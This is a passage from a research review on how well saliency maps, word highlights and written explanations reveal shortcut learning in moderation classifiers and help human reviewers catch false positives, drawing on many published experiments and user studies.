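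| Wrong labels | 10% of the training labels flipped | An image's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Weights reset to random values, layer by layer | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods barely reacted |
| Unfamiliar input | Pictures of clothing given to models trained on other images | Maps often looked like those of a model trained on clothing |

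The maps exposed the shortcut better than any other fault. When the bird-and-dog model was given backgrounds with no animal, it still chose the matching class 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that attributed the prediction entirely to the background. On SSIM, the measure of visual similarity used in the randomisation tests, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

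A second, more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78, and one of the two variants that had failed earlier scored highest, at 0.98. This comparison therefore seems to measure whether a method treats the background consistently, which is easier than giving the background the right share of the credit.

Harmless memes that annotators labelled hateful can teach a classifier to flag similar ones, and the maps are unlikely to show this problem. In the test with wrong labels, the SSIM between the maps for correctly and wrongly labelled versions of a training image was between 0.73 and 0.99. A developer who suspects bad labels should therefore read the training examples.

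Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. One of the faulty models had learned to recognise each breed by the background of the photographs.

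| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradients and SmoothGrad, the testers gave the faulty model clearly lower ratings, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the sound model. They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mostly because the predictions were wrong and rarely because of the maps. Someone investigating a false positive already knows that the prediction is wrong, so they learn nothing new from that clue.

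### Known and unknown shortcuts

Someone who plants a shortcut in the training data knows where to look for it, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difference with three cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. In each experiment, the cue was associated with a single class.

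To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue. In moderation terms, the percentage that moved is the rate at which the cue creates false positives.

They then drew maps for images containing the cue and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. They repeated this with normal models, whose maps should not match the ideal. The table gives the SSIM for two of the three tasks. Values above 0.75 indicate high similarity, and those from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity.

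| Task and method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag | Model relies on the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dog breeds, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
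| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The scores in the second column, where the model didn't use the tag, are nearly as high as those in the first, where it did. On dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model didn't use it. A developer has only one classifier and sees only one of these maps. If it highlights a logo in the corner of a flagged post, the classifier may be using the logo, or the method may mark logos whether or not the classifier uses them.

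The last column shows that the maps failed on the blur even though the researchers knew it was there. Unlike a tag, blur has no distinct position or outline because it is spread across the whole background. Images in moderation may have many similar features, such as heavy compression, a colour filter or the polish of the stock photographs in Veluru and colleagues' fake reviews. A developer who suspects one of these should change it throughout the picture and rerun the classifier.

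In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. One group knew that the model might rely on a shortcut and the other did not. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and some saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept defined by example images. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings for the models that relied on a shortcut.

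| Shown to participants | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the participants who knew about the shortcut and used TCAV rejected these models, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for finding an unknown shortcut. SmoothGrad's maps did slightly better than that suggests, raising some doubt but not enough for people to reject the model. Without any hint, SmoothGrad users gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4, while the control group's median was 4 for both.

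When a cue is known and visible, the 2022 paper recommends drawing maps for images that contain the cue and explaining the class associated with it. A false positive caused by a visible shortcut meets both conditions, because the post contains the cue and the developer explains the class that triggered the flag. This is an easier case than auditing a model on ordinary images. The developer still has to identify the cue, and the second column of the SSIM table shows why they shouldn't rely on the highlight alone to do so.

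### Rebuttals and later tests

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures in the 2022 study are hard to interpret. They made an ideal heatmap and one of pure noise for a simple task with two shapes. The measure of how well a map matches the truth gave the ideal map 1.000 and the noise 0.965. This objection may not apply as strongly to photographs and X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images. It is still a good reason to print a random map's score next to every result.

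Their own test checks whether a map contains any information about the shortcut, visible or not. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap which group a model belonged to, using 70 models from each group for training and 30 for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image.

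So the heatmaps did contain traces of a diffuse shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see such traces, which fits the user studies' results. The method is also far from usable by a moderation team, because the classifier learned from 140 models with known shortcuts, while the team has one model with an unknown fault.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, reached a more pessimistic result than either of the earlier papers. They trained CNNs to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, there was no watermark in training. The first group of models learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated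 with dogs.

They then compared five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP but again not Grad-CAM, on test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance in all three conditions. Its presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. Whether the watermark had predicted the label or appeared equally on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector that used no model produced similar pictures.

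Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. They got a similar result with a diffuse shortcut, darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures in the training data. The models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended on the test image's brightness and hardly on what the model had learned.

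The study is less damaging for work on false positives than it first appears, for two reasons. It used absolute values, which don't show whether a region raised or lowered the score. It also counted a highlight as misleading if the feature had not predicted the label in training, but such a feature can still affect the score. For example, the AUROC of the models trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where most dogs had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark must have changed some scores. A map that highlighted it could have been right about those images. It would still be wrong to infer that the model had learned the watermark as a shortcut, and removing watermarks from the training data would not address the cause.

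The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a smaller test of Grad-CAM, using a model that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on that corner 100% of the time, compared with 96% for a plain gradient map. On images without the square, it was still there 92% of the time, compared with 56%. The textbook treats the result on images without the square as an advantage, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing.

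That seems right for auditing a model, but it is a drawback for explaining one flag, since the map looks the same whether or not the square is there to cause the decision. A developer who examined a single clean image would find nothing in the corner the map highlights and might dismiss the map as noise. The result also comes from one conspicuous cue in a fixed place, the kind a coarse 7 by 7 map should handle best.

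Looking at many maps together would help with both problems. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most uses of such maps examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. They rank image regions by importance across a dataset and look for correlations with a sensitive attribute. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into labelled segments and tabulates each segment's average importance. In tests, the tables exposed shortcuts present in only a small share of the images. A table like this could show that "lettering" is unusually important in a third of a batch of false positives, which would give the developer a feature to edit.

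The same kind of test exists for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who insert known word shortcuts into the training data, confirm that the model relies on them, and check whether the attribution method ranks those words among the most important. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the best method in those experiments depended on the task, the kind of shortcut and the dataset. A team that displays word scores should therefore run the protocol on its own captions rather than pick a method from a published ranking.

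### Harmful objects with hand-drawn outlines

*Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested maps on the kind of content that moderators review. Its 790 images, some of them AI-generated, cover illegal activities, pornography, violence and extremism. Annotators outlined every object that makes an image harmful, such as a syringe, a weapon or a bloodstain, usually one to five per image.

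The method resembles occlusion but hides whole objects. The segmentation model SAM divides the picture into regions, and the software merges those that overlap heavily and keeps the highest-ranked ones. For each region, it makes one image with that region blacked out and another with everything else blacked out. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to classify each image as harmful or not, and converts the logits of "Yes" and "No" into a score. It then combines the scores for all the regions into a heatmap.

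Human experts judged the results on a random sample of 100 images. An object counted as found if the heatmap covered at least half of it. Recall is the share of outlined objects that the method found, and precision is the share of highlighted regions that were harmful.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding regions and scoring the image | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Asking Qwen2.5-VL to draw boxes | 59.4% | 98.4% |
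| LISA, a model that segments what the user describes | 54.8% | 87.0% |

The new method misses far fewer objects but highlights more harmless regions. It did best on extremist symbols, where it found every outlined object, and worst on illegal activities, with 80% recall and 70% precision. Hang and colleagues suggest that some scenes, such as a casino, have no specific object to outline.

They also tried Grad-CAM on the same vision-language model and found the maps somewhat interpretable only in the shallower layers. Overall, the maps were noisy and marked too many harmless regions. For the attention maps, they combined the last token's attention to every part of the image across all layers and concluded that the weights had no meaningful interpretation for this model.

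Hang and colleagues list Grad-CAM and attention maps among the methods to score, but they report recall and precision only for the three methods in the table. For Grad-CAM and attention maps, they show only example pictures. These pictures combine the maps from all layers, including the deeper ones that they had found uninformative, so some of the noise may come from including those layers. Their verdict is plausible, since Grad-CAM also did poorly in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, which measured the overlap between maps and reference regions. But the 2025 paper doesn't show how much worse Grad-CAM was than the new method on harmful images.

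### Finding the object and finding the cause

The hand-drawn outlines test whether a map highlights the harmful object, but someone investigating a false positive needs to know whether the map highlights what the model used. The two often coincide when the classifier is right, because a model that correctly flags a drug scene has probably used the syringe. A false positive has no harmful object to outline, so Hang and colleagues could not calculate recall or precision for harmless images and counted wrong flags instead.

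They found one wrong flag, on a picture of a pistol, among 100 photographs from ImageNet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only 100 images the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%. Random ImageNet photographs are also easy to recognize as harmless. Hang and colleagues warn that the method may mistake toy guns for real ones and see violence in a picture of someone cooking with a knife. False positives are most likely on harmless pictures like these.

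One of their errors shows how the two questions can have different answers. In a pornographic image, the heatmap gave its highest value to the two people's hair, which is a mistake according to the outlines. Hang and colleagues think that blacking out the hair damaged the meaning of the whole picture and so changed the score. If so, the heatmap correctly recorded the edit's effect on the score, although that effect was partly an artefact of the black patch. A test based on outlines penalises the map whether or not this explanation is right. It would also penalise the map if the model really did use hair as a sign of pornography, which would be the most valuable finding for a developer.

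A method designed to find harmful objects may even be less likely to find a shortcut. Hang and colleagues intended their ranking to favour large regions near the centre of the image, because they expected harmful content there. The software would probably not hide a small watermark in the corner, so the watermark could cause the flag and never appear on the heatmap.

Neat outlines are also a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, the variant Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that closely fitted the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and some of the surroundings. When the model was given only the highlighted area, its confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. The model had been using more of the hand than the tidier map showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*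 notes a similar problem among methods that score words, where those that do well on faithfulness tests often fail to pick the words that people mark as evidence. Benchmarks should therefore report faithfulness and agreement with human annotations separately, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) does for 13 attribution methods on eight image models.

A moderation team can build a test case by planting a known cause of false positives. It trains one copy of the classifier on data in which a small logo appears mostly on violating posts, and a second copy on data in which the logo is equally common in both classes. It then adds the logo to harmless posts and checks that this makes the first copy flag them but rarely has that effect on the second. The team can model its test on the shortcuts that Hasić and colleagues planted. It should also plant a word in the caption, a combination of word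 and picture, and a diffuse cue such as a colour filter, because success with a logo is weak evidence of success with the others.

Suppose the map's brightest cell falls on the logo in 90% of posts with the first copy and in 60% with the second. If only one in ten of the logos that a developer investigates is a real shortcut, just 14% of the highlighted ones will be, even though the 90% would look excellent if reported alone. To raise that 14%, the team needs a method that highlights the logo less often with the second copy, even if it misses a few more real shortcuts.

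## What reviewers do when they are shown highlights

A map that passes every faithfulness test can still be useless to a moderator, who has to judge the post rather than the classifier. Researchers have tested whether highlights help with that judgement by asking people to make the same decisions with and without them. Most of these experiments used crowdworkers and either text or ordinary photographs, and none closely matches the review of a flagged meme.

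### Word highlights on toxic comments

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) describes the closest experiment. In it, 480 crowdworkers read comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and predicted what share of other people would call each one toxic, choosing from four options that ranged from a small minority (under 25%) to a large majority (over 75%). Earlier ratings from another 108 workers determined the correct answers. Each of the 480 judged 48 of the 96 comments and earned five cents for every correct prediction.

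Some workers also saw a model's prediction, highlights or both. The model has two parts. One selects words from the comment, and the other predicts toxicity from those words alone. The highlights marked the selected words, so they are more closely tied to the prediction than an ordinary BERT attention map is. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it usually selected no words, so the worker saw no highlights.

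Carton and colleagues picked many comments that the model had misclassified, to test whether highlights help people overturn its mistakes. The model was right about only 37.5% of the comments in the experiment, compared with 86% on ordinary data. Each row of the table covers 80 workers.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Toxicity overestimated | Toxicity underestimated | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
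| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.179 | 0.276 | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.133 | 0.353 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.160 | 0.315 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.139 | 0.337 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and the single most toxic passage | 0.526 | 0.116 | 0.357 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 0.518 | 0.135 | 0.346 | 9.88 |

The paper labels its two error columns false positive and false negative rates, but both are shares of all answers. In each row, the accuracy and the two error figures add up to 1, apart from rounding. A conventional false positive rate would divide the false positives by the number of harmless comments only.

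Adding highlights to the prediction did not improve accuracy, which was 0.525 without them and 0.524 with them. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. None of the groups given help was more accurate than the group that saw only the comment.

Showing people the model's prediction raised their agreement with it from 43.2% to 53.5% of answers. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model.

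Workers who saw a prediction took 11.87 seconds per comment without highlights and 9.95 seconds with them. Those who saw only the comment took 10.16 seconds, so the highlights mainly removed a delay that the prediction had caused. Workers were presumably slower with the prediction alone because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion.

The keyword version came from a separate, much simpler model that scores each word's toxicity regardless of context. Its highlights did not explain the prediction beside them, yet people did about as well with them as with the real ones. They may have used the highlights to find offensive words and not to understand the model. If so, more faithful highlights would not have helped them. The comparison is weak, though, because the model classified about half of the comments as harmless, and those had few or no highlights in any version.

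### From over-flagging to missing

Among workers who saw no prediction, highlights reduced overestimates of toxicity from 17.9% to 13.3% of all answers but raised underestimates from 27.6% to 35.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere in the comment.

When workers also saw a prediction, the changes were in the same direction but smaller and not significant. This comparison is closer to moderation, because a moderator who opens a flagged post already knows the classifier's decision.

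Fewer overestimates could help people whose harmless posts were flagged, but whether total errors fall depends on the proportion of harmless posts in the review queue. Suppose that, without highlights, reviewers wrongly uphold the flag on 20% of harmless posts and wrongly clear 20% of violations, and that highlights change these rates to 15% and 26%. These relative changes are about the same as those among the workers who saw no prediction. The table shows the result for two queues of 1,000 flagged posts.

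| Queue | Harmless posts upheld | Violations cleared | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% harmless, no highlights | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| 70% harmless, with highlights | 105 | 78 | 183 |
| 10% harmless, no highlights | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 10% harmless, with highlights | 15 | 234 | 249 |

The same change in behaviour slightly reduces errors in the first queue and raises them by a quarter in the second. A platform that considers missed violations much worse than wrong removals might reject the highlights in both cases.

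In another experiment, described in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets that a RoBERTa model had classified as hate speech against Asian people. Six of the tweets were harmless. One group saw highlights from LIME, a method that removes words from the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the score. A second group saw a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would have passed, and a third saw no explanation.

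The researchers do not report that highlights or edited tweets made people significantly more accurate than no explanation. They report that people were more accurate with highlights than with edited tweets, but the printed averages are 47.6% and 46.5%. Given the spread of individual scores, the effect size is about 0.1, not the 0.34 in the paper. Both averages are also slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on these tweets. The tweets were hard because the researchers chose the ones the classifier was least confident about. The highlights do not seem to have helped people identify the six false positives.

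People did feel better with highlights. Their negative feelings, measured by questionnaire, increased during the task by an average of 1.7 points with highlights and 3.4 points without any explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at a few highlighted words without taking in the whole sentence. This would help moderators who read abuse all day. But if they are right, the relief comes from the same partial reading that may have made Carton and colleagues' workers miss toxic passages.

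### Image heatmaps and wrong predictions

Heatmaps can make a classifier's mistakes harder to understand. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowdworkers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to guess from five options which wrong label the classifier had chosen. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of each photograph, including one from Grad-CAM.

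Workers who saw the heatmaps guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those who did not. In a second experiment, with 200 new photographs and separate groups of workers, the figures were 63% with heatmaps and 73% without. About 150 people took part in the two experiments.

The heatmaps' effect on the workers' accuracy depended on the type of error. When the classifier had confused two similar-looking things, the heatmaps lowered accuracy from 84% to 66%. When it had relied on the surroundings, for example by predicting a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. Errors of this second type resemble a moderation classifier's shortcuts, but only 18 photographs were of this type. When the classifier had responded to one part of an object or to a different object in the picture, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps, but the difference was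 not significant.

The experiment cannot show how well Grad-CAM would work alone, because workers saw all five heatmaps together. The four incorrect options were random labels, so workers could often find the answer by choosing the label that best matched the object. The heatmaps may have distracted them from this easy strategy.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can tell from a Grad-CAM map that a prediction is wrong. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the map rather than what they already knew. Fifty people took part in each test. In one task, they saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw maps for four classes and chose the correct one.

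| Task and images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Judged the prediction correct, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class out of four, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Chose the correct class out of four, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

People believed two thirds of the model's wrong predictions about birds and a slightly larger share of its correct ones. When the model was wrong, they chose the correct class about as often as chance (25%). Kim and colleagues call the tendency to believe wrong predictions confirmation bias. The experiment does not show that the maps caused this tendency, because there was no group without maps. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. The results do show that the maps gave people little help in recognising errors.

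Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. Reviewers' saying they like heatmaps is therefore not evidence that heatmaps improve their decisions.

The best results for Grad-CAM come from a task closer to debugging. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to test how well they could learn to predict a classifier's output. Participants studied example images with the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. The table gives their accuracy after the last of three training rounds.

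| Task | No heatmaps | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Two species of fox that the classifier often confused | 58.8% | 54.1% |

On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM helped more than any of the other five methods tested. On the leaves, three gradient-based methods were significantly better than no heatmaps, but Grad-CAM was not. On the foxes, where half the examples were errors, no method helped.

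Colin and colleagues argue that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relied on, but not which features it used there. Location was enough for the huskies and wolves because the map fell on the snow or grass instead of the animal. Kit foxes and red foxes have similar ears and snouts, so a map covering the ears does not show people how the two differ. In support of this, the researchers found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Scores on deletion tests of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

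Many false positives probably resemble the foxes more than the huskies. A toy gun looks like a real one, and a surgical photograph looks like an image of violence, so a map that highlights the gun or the wound doesn't help the reviewer tell which it is. A map could help when the classifier responds to a watermark or an odd background, as with the snow, but it is most useful to the developer, who wants to know how the classifier behaves.

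*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, found a similar division across 68 user studies of image heatmaps. Heatmaps helped less often when people used the model to judge an image than when they judged the model itself, for example by predicting its answer or finding a bias. Findings of no effect or harm were common overall, and the choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

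Müller also separated right predictions from wrong ones. Highlights helped people judge the model mostly when it was wrong, and helped them judge the image mostly when the model was right. They are therefore more likely to help a developer investigating false positives, who is judging the model when it is wrong. A moderator reviewing a false positive is judging the post, and the review found few benefits for that task when the model was wrong.

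### Tags and written explanations

Explanations that identify what is wrong with a post have worked better than highlights alone. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the only one of these experiments with professional moderators. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 text posts. They saw a third of the posts as text only, a third with the rule that the post might violate, and a third with tags on the text itself, which could mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

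The general rule had no effect on speed. With tags, moderators were 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, from an average of about 18 seconds. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower, but those three had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the task.

Accuracy did not change, either overall or on the 10% of posts that broke no rule. Moderators made about 2,000 judgements on those posts in each condition, so the result is useful evidence about false positives. It suggests that tags neither misled experienced moderators into upholding wrong flags nor helped them catch more of those flags.

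Calabrese and colleagues took the tags from a dataset annotated by people, not from a classifier's attributions. They improved the tags by hand and deliberately paired some posts with wrong explanations. They decided against machine-made tags because the best available model produced them with an F1 score of only 53%. Their result therefore estimates what good explanations could do, and an attention map might save less time or none.

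Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, did find an improvement in accuracy. They recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Clickworker and compared seven conditions. The highlights came from a separate model rather than from attributions, and marked either the groups mentioned in a post or its intent, such as a threat or a derogatory remark. Other conditions showed the classifier's probability, or random versions of the highlights and probabilities.

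| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.67 | 27.0 |
| Intent tags | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Random intent tags | 0.66 | 38.3 |
| Group tags | 0.68 | 34.1 |
| Random group tags | 0.64 | 39.5 |
| Classifier's probability | 0.71 | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 0.67 | 33.7 |

The 12-percentage-point gain from intent tags is the largest in any of the moderation experiments here. Part of it may arise because the tags act as a prediction. If the model rarely marks a threat in a harmless post, people can choose an answer just by checking whether the tag is there. Carvallo and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for harmless and hateful posts, so it is unclear whether the tags would help someone recognise a false positive.

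Unfaithful maps could cause problems similar to those seen with random tags. The random tags barely reduced accuracy compared with plain text, but people took 11 to 12 seconds longer per post. People also rated the real and random probabilities almost the same, at 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5, so they apparently could not tell them apart.

Written explanations are even less like heatmaps, but one experiment with them included actual false positives. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 crowdworkers to sort 30 social media posts into four levels of severity. Ten were harmless posts that a toxicity classifier had flagged, ten were toxic posts that it had missed, and ten were easy. Some workers saw explanations of the prejudice that a post implied, or of why it was harmless. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

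| Explanation | Harmless but flagged | Toxic but missed | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 44.1% | 85.4% |
| Only the group targeted | 57.7% | 45.9% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 46.5% | 85.1% |
| Written by experts | 63.7% | 51.3% | 84.4% |

Expert explanations helped people with both false positives and false negatives. GPT-3.5's explanations did not help with the false positives, even though it had classified nine of the ten correctly. It was right on only 60% of toxic posts, and its mistakes misled people. One joke implied that people from Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a harmless joke about two websites, and the share of workers who answered correctly fell from 55.4% without an explanation to 39.8% with it. Current models would probably write better explanations, but the result still suggests that an explanation can do harm when it persuasively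 repeats the classifier's mistake.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

Reviewers' average accuracy over all posts can hide how highlights affect their decisions on false positives. If the classifier is usually right, highlights that make reviewers more likely to agree with it will raise their average accuracy but make them worse at clearing harmless posts it wrongly flagged.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a way to separate these effects. People first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. They over-rely on the AI if they change a right answer to follow wrong advice, and rely on it appropriately if they change a wrong answer after receiving correct advice. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Nobody can tell whether a moderator relied on the flag, either, if they saw it before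 forming an opinion.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) recorded the answers needed for this calculation. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's suggestion.

| Advice and first answer | Answers | Changed after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 203 | 94 changed to a wrong answer (46%) |
| AI right, person wrong | 481 | 200 changed to the right answer (42%) |

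People abandoned right answers after bad advice about as often as they corrected wrong answers after good advice. They seem to have been poor at telling good advice from bad. The experiment later added explanations, including a visual one for some participants, but the paper reports two conflicting results for its effect on accuracy, so it remains unclear whether such displays help.

More recent AI models have not removed this difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points,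 which was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test heatmaps. Participants also saw the answers and explanations together, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did separate the two. They gave 27 students visual puzzles with one piece of a pattern missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either an occlusion heatmap or a text written by a language model.

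| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation also did not help them recover from wrong AI answers. In the trials where the researchers checked this, students given a wrong answer were 33.7% accurate both before and after seeing the explanation.

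A second experiment split 100 other students into five groups. One group had no help, and the other four each had a different kind. Students who saw heatmaps were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. With 20 students per group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used verbal logic questions, explanations did help people reject wrong advice. Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanation corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers. The students who read explanations also agreed with more of its right answers. Explanations therefore don't always increase over-reliance, though even these students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems because people can check them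 against the question. A heatmap over a picture gives a reviewer much less to check.

### How far the results apply to moderation

No published experiment appears to have tested image heatmaps with working moderators. Research on how to display images to them has mostly aimed to reduce the emotional burden of the work. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites studies in which turning images grey, blurring them or making them look like cartoons did this without reducing accuracy. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) includes a human evaluation in a simulated moderation process for memes, but its explanations are written interpretations of the meme. The case against heatmaps in review therefore rests on evidence from other tasks, which may not transfer well for several reasons.

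Most of the participants were untrained. A moderator who knows the rules might use a highlight to find the relevant part of a post and then apply a standard that crowdworkers lack. Moderators could also learn over months which highlights to ignore. The Snapchat study is the best evidence on this. Its moderators became faster but not more accurate, even with better explanations than a classifier could have supplied. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags. Most said they ignored the general rule or looked at it only when in doubt, so experienced moderators may also protect themselves from poor explanations by not reading them.

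The error rates were artificial too. Carton and colleagues used a model that was right about 37.5% of comments and told workers that it was "not entirely reliable". This probably made people more sceptical than they would be of a system that is usually right, so the experiment may underestimate over-reliance. However, flags in a review queue could be about as inaccurate. On the hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 posts, only 31% of the flags were correct. In the Snapchat study, by contrast, 90% of the posts broke a rule. Moderators who rarely see a harmless post may treat explanations differently from those who mostly see harmless ones.

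The moderation experiments also used only text. Highlights may save time in a long comment because readers can skip the rest, but most people take in a photograph at a glance. A heatmap could still help reviewers find a small symbol in a crowded scene, if the symbol is large enough to locate on a 7 by 7 grid. For memes, separate maps of the image and text don't show how the two interact, so a reviewer who saw the skunk and the word "smell" highlighted would still have to work out the insult.

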